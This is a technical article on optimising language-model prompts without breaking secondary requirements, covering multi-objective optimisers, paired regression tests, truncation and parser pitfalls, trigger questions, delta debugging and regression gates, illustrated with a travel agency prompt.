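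Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, studied how to find the best prompt under such a limit with few tests. They knew of no earlier work on prompt optimisation with hard limits. Their method tests a fixed set of prompts in rounds. After each round, it ranks the prompts that seem to meet the limit by their main score, ranks the others below them by how close they come to meeting it, and drops the lowest. They call prompts that break the limit but beat the best acceptable prompt on the main score "deceiver arms". The rewrite without visa reminders would be a deceiver arm if it also raised accuracy.

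They tested the method on news summaries, using overlap with a reference summary as the main score and setting a limit on brevity. In the two most favourable settings, with 100 candidate prompts, it reached more than 80% and 90% of the best possible score, while spreading the tests evenly reached 20% to 50%. For these figures, a prompt counted as acceptable if it came within 10% of the limit, so the limit wasn't strictly enforced. The experiments also didn't include any requirement like the agency's.

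Under their error bound, the number of tests needed grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap to be detected. One such gap is the margin by which the best acceptable prompt clears the limit. If that prompt has 95% compliance and this margin is the smallest gap, a limit of 94% takes about 25 times as many tests as a limit of 90%.

**A Pareto front** removes the need to choose weights in advance. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The front is the set of prompts that no other prompt dominates, and a person chooses from it at the end. GEPA's pool of candidates is similar, but it compares prompts across examples rather than requirements.

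With 20 separate requirements, a front hardly narrows the choice. If one prompt were equally likely to be better or worse than another on each requirement, independently, it would dominate the other with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, so nearly every candidate would stay on the front. Two or three measures are more practical, such as accuracy, cost and the worst fall in compliance.

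### Optimising against every check

Yang and colleagues used their prompts with 19 requirements to test whether scoring every requirement helps. COPRO used only a judge's general rating of each output, from 1 to 10. COPRO-R and the Bayesian search used the average of all 20 checks, and OpenAI's one-shot rewriter used no score.

The next table gives average compliance, with prompt length in tokens in brackets. The last column comes from a separate test on a real website-building prompt with 25 requirements.

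| Optimiser | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (342) | 80.3% (299) | 83.5% (303) | 44.1% (431) |
| OpenAI | 77.4% (765) | 79.8% (1,233) | 84.5% (664) | 50.4% (1,158) |
| COPRO | 80.4% (351) | 78.5% (234) | 86.8% (207) | Not tested |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% (337) | 81.1% (281) | 91.3% (220) | 53.5% (654) |
| Bayesian | 77.3% (187) | 81.0% (170) | 92.2% (147) | 47.4% (121) |

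Over the first three tasks, COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average, the Bayesian search 3.8, COPRO 2.2 and OpenAI's rewriter 0.8. Only the two optimisers that used the individual checks improved scores on all three tasks. But both gained less than one point on travel advice, where results varied by two to four points from prompt to prompt.

Some of COPRO-R's lead over COPRO came from a larger budget. Both tried nine prompts, but COPRO-R's 20 checks cost more than COPRO's one general rating. The researchers then let COPRO try 60 prompts, which brought both to about $5 per run. COPRO's score on code explanation rose by 3.6 points, and COPRO-R's lead shrank to 0.2. This test covered one task and 20 prompts. COPRO also took 2.8 times as long, because it has to try prompts one after another, while checks can run in parallel.

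The comparison also favours COPRO-R because the same checks guided its search and measured its final result, although on different inputs. If the judge has a systematic fault, COPRO-R could have learned to exploit it, and that would appear as an improvement in the final score. A second judge or a set of human labels, kept out of the optimisation, would show how much of the gain is real.

Individual checks are still useful despite the equal-budget result, because they show the developer which requirement is now followed less often. A general rating can raise average compliance but can't show this. COPRO-R made little use of this information, since it averaged the checks into one number.

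The Bayesian search produced the shortest prompts. Yang and colleagues report a 41% to 45% reduction in tokens, though the lengths in their table imply 43% to 51%. The reduction for the website prompt was 71.9%, but the resulting prompt did worse than OpenAI's much longer one. Besides format requirements, the search was more likely than average to drop lines from developers' own prompts (57.9%) and lines that apply to every input (56.5%). For code explanation, it most often kept the lines about execution order, error handling and dependencies.

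A developer can accept such deletions more safely if the checks for the deleted lines stay in the score. Yang and colleagues recommend running the whole list of checks in the background and reselecting the prompt's lines whenever the model changes. For example, if a new model stops giving currencies by default, the check for them will fail even though the prompt no longer mentions them.

### Feedback on several criteria at once

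As the number of checks grows, one piece of written feedback in an optimiser such as GEPA or TextGrad may have to cover several of them. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, studied the effect by using TextGrad to optimise a prompt for a judge that rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the article. They measured quality by the Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and those of human experts, averaged over the four criteria. The correlation is 1 if both rank the summaries in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

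Each of TextGrad's three stages (criticising the outputs, suggesting edits and rewriting the prompt) could handle the criteria separately or jointly. The researchers tested four arrangements, from fully separate to fully joint, each producing a single prompt for all four criteria. As a baseline, they optimised a separate prompt for each criterion. They ran all five with and without a validation rule that rejected rewrites that increased the average error, for ten configurations in total.

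With Qwen3 models, six of the ten arrangements never improved on the initial instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5". All six used a single prompt, and the other two single-prompt arrangements gained only 0.012 and 0.007. Separate prompts gained 0.031 with the validation rule and 0.015 without it. The rule was useful mainly as a safeguard. Without it, one single-prompt arrangement fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh round.

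Darshan and Divekar had another model rate how well the suggested edits focused on a given criterion. The average was 9.0 out of 10 when the second stage handled one criterion at a time, and 3.7 when it handled all four. The rewriting model followed the suggestions closely in every arrangement (7.8 to 8.8 out of 10), so the researchers blame the quality of the feedback.

The drop in focus probably overstates the problem. The scale gives low marks to feedback that mostly concerns other criteria, so four precise paragraphs, one for each criterion, would also score badly. The researchers, however, had limited the feedback to three paragraphs. Focused feedback also wasn't enough by itself, because the arrangements that kept the second stage separate gained at most 0.007.

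The instructions also interfered with each other when the judge used them. The researchers took the best instruction for each criterion from the separate runs and put all four in one prompt. The correlation was 0.220, lower than with separate prompts (0.305) or the initial prompt (0.284). They also tried other ways of choosing the instructions, and every combination did worse than the initial prompt.

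Their explanation is that long instructions draw attention away from short ones, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four. The results for single criteria don't fit this explanation well. Relevance, which had the shortest instruction, rose from 0.208 with the initial prompt to 0.257 with the combined one, while consistency fell from 0.256 to 0.105.

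Stronger models did better. With DeepSeek v4, all four single-prompt arrangements gained 0.026 to 0.039 and finished at 0.409 to 0.429. Separate prompts gained more (0.117) but started lower and finished at 0.403. The feedback was still much less focused when it covered all criteria at once. This suggests that a strong model can improve a prompt despite the dilution, although the study covers only one dataset, with three runs per configuration.

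For the travel agency, adding a check for a requirement to the score is therefore safer than mentioning that requirement in every piece of feedback. A program can run all 20 checks and tell the proposer only about the one or two requirements whose scores fell most, with examples of replies that broke them. In the next round, the program has to run all the checks again on the complete prompt, because an instruction that works alone may fail beside the others. The experiment with combined instructions gives a reason not to optimise 20 lines separately and paste the results together.

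The study also found that, with the short initial instructions, a judge that rated all four criteria in one call agreed with the experts at least as well as judges that rated them in separate calls. This was true for both model families. Grouping a few short checks into one call could therefore save money, provided the developer validates the grouped judge in the same way.

### Optimisers with several objectives

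Some optimisers search for a Pareto front directly. *Pareto Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduced ParetoPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It compares pairs of prompts and learns from which one dominates the other, so it doesn't need to combine the measures into one number. A typical trade-off is between accuracy and conciseness in a summary. According to a later review in *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026), the ParetoPrompt experiments concentrated on performance and style. They don't show whether the method would preserve a rule about refunds.

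MO-CAPO, the optimiser that Büssing and colleagues propose themselves, balances accuracy against the cost of running the prompt:

$$\text{cost} = w_{\text{in}} \times \text{input tokens} + w_{\text{out}} \times \text{output tokens}$$

The weights reflect what a provider charges. MO-CAPO creates new prompts by combining and altering old ones, then tests each in blocks of about 30 examples. It compares the new prompt with the most similar prompt on the current front and stops testing if the new one is dominated. Stopping early saved enough calls to try up to 5.7 times as many prompts as a standard method that always used all 300 examples. MO-CAPO found better trade-offs than that method in eight of 12 combinations of model and task, and its most accurate prompts were about as accurate as GEPA's.

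The four tasks were sorting news by topic, school maths, telling opinions from facts, and short programming problems. None of them tested compliance with other requirements in the prompt, and the cost objective could make the optimiser more likely to drop such requirements. Suppose a candidate is the agency's prompt without the refund line. If accuracy and reply length don't change, the candidate costs slightly less and so dominates the original. An optimiser that scores accuracy alone would score the two prompts equally and might keep the line by chance, but MO-CAPO would favour the prompt without it.

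Other recent methods have the same gap. *MOPrompt* (Câmara, Luz and colleagues, 2025) also optimised accuracy and length, and matched its baselines' best accuracy with 31% fewer tokens. *MOPO* (2025) used three measures of emotion in generated text. Of the methods that Büssing and colleagues review, Survival of the Safest (2024) comes closest to a product rule. It balances performance against security and picks the final prompt with a weighted sum.

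The mathematics in *MO-CAPO* allows further objectives, so a developer could add the worst fall in compliance as a third. The original prompt would then stay on the front if every cheaper prompt with the same accuracy broke a requirement more often. The small blocks would need changing, though. If 5% of questions involve a foreign trip, a block of 30 has only one or two of them, so a single missing reminder could make a good candidate look as if it had lost the visa line.

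## Testing outputs for broken requirements

Even if the metric covers every requirement, the new prompt may score well only because a check is faulty or the sample is small. The developer therefore needs a separate test on questions that the optimiser hasn't used. A simple test is to run the old and new prompts on the same questions and compare each pair of replies.

### Counting new violations and repairs

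Suppose the travel agency tests the currency requirement on 200 questions about prices. Each question falls into one of four groups:

| | New prompt meets it | New prompt breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt meets it** | 173 | 15 |
| **Old prompt breaks it** | 7 | 5 |

The 15 questions in the top right are new violations, and the seven in the bottom left are repairs. The net regression is the difference between them, divided by the number of test questions:

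$$\text{net regression} = \frac{\text{new violations} - \text{repairs}}{\text{test items}} = \frac{15 - 7}{200} = 4\%$$

A developer who only counted violations would see a rise from 12 to 20 but wouldn't know that 22 replies had changed. The pairs also show which 15 replies to read.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the prompt, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. The agency runs the old prompt twice to measure this noise. Suppose the second run has three new violations and two repairs. The new-violation rate from noise alone is then 1.5%, compared with 7.5% for the rewrite, so the rewrite has clearly changed the replies.

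It is less clear that the rewrite made the replies worse overall. If it had no overall effect, each of the 22 changed replies would be equally likely to be a new violation or a repair, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would happen about 13% of the time. With 15 new violations and one repair, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. This calculation is called the exact McNemar test. An agency that runs it on 20 requirements should expect about one to look significant at the 5% level by chance, so it makes sense to retest the worst few on fresh questions.

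A small change in the total score can hide many changed answers. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* compared answers before and after optimisation on 49 questions about hearsay, the legal rule on second-hand statements. With GPT-4o-mini, the optimised prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, so the number of correct answers fell by only one although 17 outcomes changed. The paper also gives a rough estimate of noise from another benchmark. Rerunning an unchanged prompt changed one of 42 outcomes, while using an optimised prompt changed ten, though the two runs had different starting prompts.

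Results for groups of related questions are often more useful than the overall rate or a single reply. *CASPER* (2026) recommends such groups, known as slices, for regression tests of language-model systems. The agency could have one slice for foreign trips and another for cancelled flights. One missing visa reminder may be noise, but five in the foreign-trip slice would be worth investigating even if the overall rate barely changed.

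The test questions should stay the same between runs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set that includes past failures. The developer reruns it whenever the prompt, the model or the underlying documents change, and looks for broken constraints rather than differences in wording.

### Three optimisers and four requirements

Han and Kim ran a paired test of this kind on GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs and recorded them in a marked version of their code repository rather than an external registry.

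They used three tasks. HotpotQA supplies several paragraphs with each question, some of them irrelevant. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a single passage. IFEval has no separate list of requirements, so for that task they measured compliance with each of its nine groups of instructions. For the two question-answering tasks, the initial prompt had a short task description and one sentence for each of these requirements:

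| Requirement | What the prompt asks for | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One JSON object and nothing else | The whole reply is valid JSON with the exact keys |
| Citation (HotpotQA only) | Titles of the supporting paragraphs | Every cited title is in the input, with at least one citation if the question is answerable |
| Abstention | "UNANSWERABLE" if the context isn't sufficient | The answer is that word when the question is unanswerable |
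| Length | An answer of at most 20 words | The number of words |

The optimisers received only the target metric. For question answering, this was exact match, the share of answerable questions for which the answer matched the reference. The training and validation questions were all answerable, so the abstention requirement never applied during optimisation. The test sets included 150 unanswerable questions out of 450 for HotpotQA and 200 out of 400 for SQuAD 2.0.

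Claude Haiku 4.5 was the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the proposer. Each of the three optimisers ran three times on each of three tasks, making 27 runs, and another 27 runs tested a gate. Each run could call the task model up to 500 times and tried between one and ten distinct prompts. On the question-answering tasks, replies were limited to 200 tokens.

How the code scored replies without JSON turned out to be important. To score exact match and check citation, abstention and length, it looked for the first JSON object anywhere in the reply. If it found none, it marked the answer wrong and counted the reply as breaking every citation, abstention and length requirement that applied.

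The HotpotQA results looked bad for the unscored requirements. The last three rows give net regression in percentage points, so a positive number means more violations than before:

| HotpotQA, 200-token limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Citation | | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
| Abstention | | +18.9 | +22.4 | +10.4 |
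| Length | | +26.6 | +46.1 | +13.6 |

Exact match rose by 21 to 34 points while the model apparently became much worse at citing, abstaining and keeping answers short. Noise can't explain this, because two runs of the initial prompt produced new violations on at most 0.7% of items. All three optimisers caused regressions by the criterion Han and Kim had set in advance.

The abstention row understates the change because net regression divides by all 450 questions, of which only 150 were unanswerable. With GEPA's prompts, the model abstained on 32.7% of those 150, down from 89.3%.

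The other two tasks gave little sign of harm. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match more than doubled from 35.0%, abstention improved by 2.0 to 5.7 points, and compliance with the length limit hardly changed. The target metric can therefore improve greatly without harming other requirements. On IFEval, the initial prompt already scored 90.8% and the optimisers barely changed it. A few instruction groups met the formal criterion for regression because a single item changed in all three repetitions, but Han and Kim don't treat these cases as evidence.

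### Why the citations disappeared

On HotpotQA, violations of the three content requirements rose and fell together from run to run. A model that cites badly has no obvious reason to also write long answers, so Han and Kim suspected a common cause and examined the stored replies.

Most of the missing citations were in replies with no JSON object, which accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. The code found no object in 29.5% of replies across the optimised HotpotQA prompts, compared with 0.7% for the initial prompt. These replies started by restating the question and working through the paragraphs, and all of them were exactly 200 tokens long because the model had run out of space before it reached the answer.

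When Han and Kim counted only the questions for which both prompts had produced a readable object, citations improved slightly and the other two requirements changed by one point at most. This comparison could be misleading by itself, since it leaves out the questions with the longest reasoning, which may also be the hardest. They therefore reran the initial prompt and the nine optimised ones with a limit of 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else. All 4,500 replies finished normally and contained a readable object:

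| HotpotQA, 1,024-token limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Citation | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Abstention | | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Length | | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The regressions almost disappeared. MIPROv2 went from the lowest exact match of the three optimisers to the highest, so a developer who compared them at 200 tokens would have ranked them differently.

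The optimised prompts led the model to reason before it answered. This probably helped with questions that need several facts, although Han and Kim didn't test the effect of reasoning separately. The optimisers also worked under the 200-token limit, but they still selected these prompts because the extra correct answers outnumbered those lost to the limit.

Some replies still broke the instruction to output only JSON at 1,024 tokens. Between 26% and 62% of replies under the optimised prompts had reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 2.7% under the initial prompt. The optimised prompts also produced longer replies, with 90% fitting within 235 to 355 tokens, compared with 85 tokens under the initial prompt.

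Reading the prompts would have given little warning of these regressions, because almost all the key phrases survived. Han and Kim had planned to explore whether regressions were concentrated in prompts that had lost a requirement's key phrase, but only two of the 63 cases had lost it. Two cases are too few for a comparison, so the result doesn't show that deleting a requirement is harmless.

Reasoning sometimes appears in the reply by design rather than as an accident of the search. The optimiser in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* is instructed never to add "output only the answer" to a prompt, because the task model needs room to reason and the scoring code checks only the final answer line. That is sensible on a benchmark, but replies on the agency's website should contain only the answer.

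The first result still showed a real failure if the agency's product had a 200-token limit, because a customer whose reply stopped in the middle of the reasoning would get no answer. The rerun does change the remedy. The developer should raise the limit or stop the preamble, and would waste time rewriting the citation rule.

The evidence for truncation is strong for these prompts, since only the limit changed between the two runs, but Han and Kim chose this analysis after seeing the results. It also covers only one task and one task model, and they planned a repeat with an open-weight model but didn't run it. Their search budgets were smaller than in the optimisers' original papers, and a longer search could find prompts that do more or less damage. With only three HotpotQA runs per optimiser, the study could easily have missed small regressions. Han and Kim estimate that it could reliably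 detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more.

The study provides the least evidence about format, because the optimisers could hardly make the format score worse. With the initial prompt, 90.4% of HotpotQA replies and 99.5% of SQuAD 2.0 replies already failed the strict JSON check, mostly because the model put a code fence (a line of special characters that marks a block of code) around the object.

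### Separating unreadable replies from wrong ones

A single failure can therefore look like several broken requirements. To avoid this, before checking the content, the developer can check whether each reply finished and whether a program can read it. Yang (2026) recorded both separately from correctness in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 replies from Qwen models to maths problems ended without a final answer. A plain accuracy score would have counted them as wrong answers.

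For the agency, the results of these checks point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The reply stops at the token limit | A preamble or a long answer | Rerun with a higher limit |
| The reply is complete, but only a tolerant parser finds the object | Text or a code fence around the object | Fix the format instruction or the website's parser |
| The reply is complete, but no parser finds an object | The model has abandoned the format | Restore the format line |
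| Both parsers find the object, but the currency is missing | The model isn't following the currency requirement | Look for the line that caused it |

The developer should save the reason each reply ended, which most model providers report. Han and Kim hadn't saved it for the main runs and had to infer truncation from the token counts. Running both prompts at the product's own output limit and at a much higher one also helps identify truncation. Violations that disappear at the higher limit come from truncation, and those that remain need another explanation.

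*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that 65% of replies to the general-knowledge test MMLU and 57% of replies to the medical test MedQA were cut off. It recommends an output limit high enough to keep the truncation rate below 5%.

The choice of parser matters just as much. This table estimates how many HotpotQA replies three kinds of parser would fail to read, using Han and Kim's figures:

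| Parser | Token limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the bare JSON object | 200 | 90.4% | 80.8% | 67.3% | 36.4% |
| Removes a code fence but can't skip a preamble | 1,024 | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |
| Finds the first object anywhere | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Finds the first object anywhere | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

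The second row is inferred from the share of replies with a preamble, because Han and Kim didn't test such a parser. With the strictest parser, all three optimisers seem to have improved the format. With one that removes code fences, they have made it much worse. With the most tolerant parser and enough tokens, there is no difference. The row that matches a product's own code is the relevant one, but a tolerant parser can still show whether an unreadable reply contained a good answer.

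A low score can also come from a fault in the parser. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) ran two parsers on the same 50 replies from a small model that classified security logs. The strict parser didn't recognise the label "Threat Type:" and gave the model 0% for identifying threats, while the tolerant parser gave it 76%. Both parsers could read the severity label, and both gave the model 58% for severity. If the score for one field collapses while another stays the same, the developer should check the parser before blaming the prompt.

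### Questions that trigger rare requirements

Parsing faults appear in ordinary questions, but a conditional requirement needs questions written to trigger it. If half the replies to such questions reveal the fault, five questions are enough for 95% detection, because

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

By the same formula as before, a random sample needs far more questions. The next table assumes that 5% of ordinary questions involve a foreign trip:

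| Share of relevant replies without the reminder | Trigger questions needed | Random questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 119 |
| 20% | 14 | 299 |
| 10% | 29 | 598 |

With five questions for each of 20 requirements, the agency would have 100 test questions, and running both prompts on all of them would take 200 replies. Running both prompts on 119 random questions would take 238 replies and test only the visa reminder.

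Good trigger questions don't mention the requirement. A customer who asks about visas will get an answer about visas whether or not the prompt has a reminder. The agency might use questions like these:

| Requirement | Question | Why it is a good test |
|---|---|---|
| Visa reminder | What time does the Hanoi flight leave? | A complete answer seems to need only a time |
| No refund promise | You cancelled my flight, so I'll get my money back, won't I? | It invites the model to agree |
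| Currency | How much more is the Tokyo hotel than the Osaka one? | The model has to calculate a price, and may leave off the currency |
| JSON only | Which Rome package is cheapest for a family of five? | The comparison encourages reasoning before the answer |

The set also needs some near misses, such as a domestic flight, because a rewrite can make the model add the visa reminder everywhere. Adapting existing questions is an easy way to get triggers. Han and Kim made their 150 unanswerable HotpotQA questions by removing the paragraphs that contained the evidence.

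Five questions can detect a severe loss, but they can't show that a requirement is safe. If all five replies pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. This calculation assumes that the replies fail independently, so five questions about the Hanoi flight would be weaker evidence than questions about five different trips. Trigger questions are also deliberately unusual, so their failure rate isn't the rate ordinary customers would experience.

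Language models can help write the questions. Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025) built *PromptPex*, a tool that extracts single rules from a prompt and writes test inputs for each rule and for its opposite. For example, one prompt asked for only the grammatical tag of a word. The opposite rule would also allow the name of the part of speech, and it led the tool to test the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb.

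The tool's evaluation covered 22 prompts and four task models. On average, its inputs led to more rule-breaking replies than inputs from a model carefully instructed to write good tests. Inputs based on the opposite rules led to the most. A language model judged the replies, and each test ran only once per model, so some of the failures may be noise or mistakes by the judge.

As with the score, the agency would have to give both the tool and the judge the old prompt's requirements, in case the optimiser has dropped some. The judge in the *PromptPex* experiments didn't receive the test input, so it couldn't have determined whether a reply concerned a foreign trip. To check conditional requirements, a judge needs both the question and the reply.

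### Finding the line responsible

After a trigger question exposes a real loss, the developer still has to find its cause. Reading the prompt may suggest an explanation, but only a test can confirm it. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) write that proving the cause of a failure in ordinary software means removing that cause and showing that the failure no longer occurs.

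If the prompts differ in only a few places, the developer can undo the differences one at a time, rerunning the trigger questions after each. This means restoring an old line to the new prompt or removing a line that the optimiser added. If restoring the old visa line brings back the reminder, the loss of that line was part of the cause.

With dozens of differences, a search by halves is faster. Cleve and Zeller's method, delta debugging, starts from a version that works and a version that fails, and treats the second as the first plus a list of changes. Suppose the agency's optimiser made eight changes. Under the old prompt, 19 of 20 replies about foreign trips had the visa reminder, but only nine have it under the new one. The developer calls a version broken if fewer than 15 replies have it, so that a few random differences don't matter. The search might go like this:

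| Changes added to the old prompt | Replies with the reminder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 19 | Works |
| 5 to 8 | 8 | Broken |
| 5 and 6 | 19 | Works |
| 7 and 8 | 9 | Broken |
| 7 | 18 | Works |
| 8 | 10 | Broken |

Change 8 is the new line "Answer in one sentence". The search took six tests, only two fewer than testing the eight changes separately. But if one of 64 changes had caused the failure, the same search would have taken at most 12 tests.

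Sometimes neither half of the changes breaks the prompt, because two changes cause the failure only in combination. The method then tests smaller groups, as well as the full list with each group left out. At the end, removing any single remaining change makes the failure disappear. In the worst case, this takes $n^2 + 3n$ tests for $n$ changes, which is 88 for the agency's eight.

The developer should then remove change 8 from the complete new prompt and run the questions again. If the reminder is still missing, there is a second cause. For example, the optimiser might have added the one-sentence rule and also dropped the visa line. Either change alone could be enough to lose the reminder, so undoing only one would not restore it.

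Grouping related changes can make the search much shorter. Cleve and Zeller searched 8,721 edits in an update to the GNU debugger for the one that caused a fault. This took 470 tests, but only 97 when they grouped the edits by function. In a prompt, the natural way to group changes is by requirement, with old and new wording matched as in the earlier line-by-line comparison. Prompts are also easier to test in one respect, because a model will answer under any mixture of old and new lines, whereas most partial versions of the debugger gave no usable result. Some mixtures may contradict themselves, however.

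*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to remove unnecessary worked examples from prompts. Finding which instruction an optimiser spoiled would need a test of whether a requirement fails, rather than whether accuracy holds up.

A line that makes no difference when removed isn't necessarily redundant. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removed parts of prompts one at a time and generated five answers to each version. One prompt contained a puzzle whose answer was one hour and an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one. The model answered "1" every time, both with and without the instruction. A developer who only looks for changed answers can't distinguish an instruction the model ignores from one it would follow without being told. The check for the requirement can, because compliance is low when the model ignores the instruction and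 high when it would follow it anyway.

The same method could show which words in the optimised prompts caused the preamble, a question Han and Kim left open. A tester could remove the likely sentences one at a time and rerun the HotpotQA questions at both token limits. If removing a sentence stopped the preamble and also lowered exact match at 1,024 tokens, that would support the idea that the reasoning produced the gain.

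Asking a language model why a reply failed may not be a reliable substitute for these tests. A public dataset from a 2026 master's thesis offers minor evidence of this. It contains 1,695 replies from optimisation runs that did worse than a hand-written prompt, and a language model labelled most of them with one of five causes. In the part on school maths with MIPROv2, several runs produced the same single-sentence prompt, and two of those runs included almost the same reply to the same question. The model attributed one failure to an answer format that the scoring code couldn't read and the other to instructions missing from the prompt, which would lead a developer to different fixes.

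Accuracy in that part of the dataset fell from 96.9% to 96.5%, a drop smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of the hand-written prompt, so there may have been nothing to explain. The explanation about format is also doubtful. The model's output often gave the box around a reply's answer as the cause, but if the scoring code couldn't read boxed answers, a prompt that often produced them could hardly have scored 96.5%.

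The dataset's documentation also reports that when the labelling model received replies from runs that had not underperformed, it still named a failure in 79% of cases. The thesis author labelled 50 replies without seeing the model's labels and agreed with it on 47, but he had written the categories and knew that the runs had underperformed. A label like "missing instruction" is therefore best treated as a suggestion about which line to restore first.

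## Gates, protected text and the decision to release

Once tests have shown which requirements a new prompt breaks, the developer has to decide whether to use it. A gate can automate part of this decision. It is a rule that penalises or rejects a prompt for breaking a requirement, whatever its score. A gate is easy to write, but one that is too strict will also reject good prompts.

### Two simple gates

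Han and Kim tested two gates in the study of three optimisers described in the last section. They decided in advance to count a gate as successful if it cut new violations by at least half and lowered the target metric by no more than one point. Neither gate met both conditions on the question-answering tasks.

**The selection gate** runs after the optimiser finishes. It retests the run's three best candidates on the validation questions and on 50 extra questions that have no answer. A candidate passes only if its net regression is zero or less on every unscored requirement. The gate then selects the best candidate that passed, or the initial prompt if none did.

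On HotpotQA, the gate rejected all 21 optimised candidates, so all nine runs ended with the initial prompt. Violations returned to the noise floor, and the runs lost the whole gain in accuracy. On SQuAD 2.0, the gate kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs. Average exact match was 50% to 61%, compared with 72% to 78% without the gate.

**The in-loop gate** works during the search. If a reply breaks any requirement that applies to it, it scores zero even if the answer is right, and the proposer receives a description of the violation. These are the results on HotpotQA:

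| HotpotQA, 200-token limit | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match without the gate | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match with the gate | 47.4% | 18.6% | 37.7% |
| Strictly valid JSON without the gate | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
| Strictly valid JSON with the gate | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |

With GEPA and TextGrad, new violations fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement, but exact match also fell, by 6 and 14 points. One TextGrad run nearly succeeded. It removed over 90% of new violations and scored 1.7 points higher, but the margin of error included a loss of up to 1.3 points, slightly more than the limit. MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs.

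The 200-token limit makes both results hard to interpret. Most of the HotpotQA violations came from replies that ran out of space, so rejecting these prompts at the selection gate was correct for a product with that limit. But a product with a higher limit would have lost prompts that were far more accurate and cited sources just as well. Han and Kim didn't rerun this gate at 1,024 tokens. It would probably still have rejected some candidates, because GEPA and TextGrad had an average net regression of half a point on abstention even at that limit.

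When retested at 1,024 tokens, the prompts from the in-loop gate reached an exact match of 54.9% for GEPA and 42.8% for TextGrad, 7 and 12 points lower than without the gate. The gated prompts produced less reasoning before the answer, which may explain the loss. But the search had still used the 200-token limit, so we don't know how much the gate would lower exact match if the optimiser searched with a higher limit.

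The initial prompt was also faulty, as more than 90% of its replies failed the strict JSON check. The selection gate compares candidates with the initial prompt, so a candidate could fail this check just as often and still pass on format. The in-loop gate applies an absolute standard, so the initial prompt's validation score was about 5% on HotpotQA and zero on SQuAD 2.0. MIPROv2 never moved on from the initial prompt. Its proposer received the same kind of feedback as the others, and Han and Kim could not explain why it failed.

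A developer can avoid this problem by running every check on the old prompt before switching on a gate. If nearly all replies fail a check, either the prompt or the check needs fixing first. The choice of questions also affects which failures a gate can penalise. Only the selection gate, with its 50 extra questions, could penalise a failure to abstain.

### How much regression to tolerate

In three HotpotQA runs, the selection gate retested the initial prompt as a candidate and flagged it as a regression because it scored one or two questions worse than its own earlier result. We should expect this from a rule that allows no net regression.

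Suppose that rerunning an unchanged prompt produces on average one new violation and one repair for a given requirement. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two counts, and assume that they are independent and follow Poisson distributions, the usual model for counts of rare events. They are equal with probability

$$P(X = Y) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}\right)^2 \approx 0.31$$

Otherwise, either count is equally likely to be the larger, so

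$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1 - 0.31}{2} \approx 0.35$$

The gate would therefore reject an unchanged prompt about 35% of the time because of this one requirement. If the prompt had 20 such requirements and they varied independently, it would pass all of them about once in 5,000 attempts.

The remedy is to allow a small net regression, $t$. The next table shows how often an unchanged prompt would fail under the same assumptions.

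| Net regression allowed, in questions | Fails on one requirement | Fails on at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 13% | 94% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3% |

To keep the false-alarm rate for all $m$ requirements below $\alpha$, the developer can choose the smallest $t$ for which

$$P(X - Y > t) \le \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

With 20 requirements and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.25% and the tolerance is four questions, or two percentage points on a 200-question test.

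The noise floor gives the average count for the calculation. In the currency example from the last section, rerunning the old prompt gave three new violations and two repairs, so the average is about 2.5 and the tolerance rises to six questions. One rerun gives only a rough estimate, so it's better to average several. The rewrite had a net regression of eight questions, so it would fail. But a rewrite can change many replies without making them worse overall, and its net regression then varies more than a rerun's. A failure is therefore a reason to retest on new questions before rejecting the prompt.

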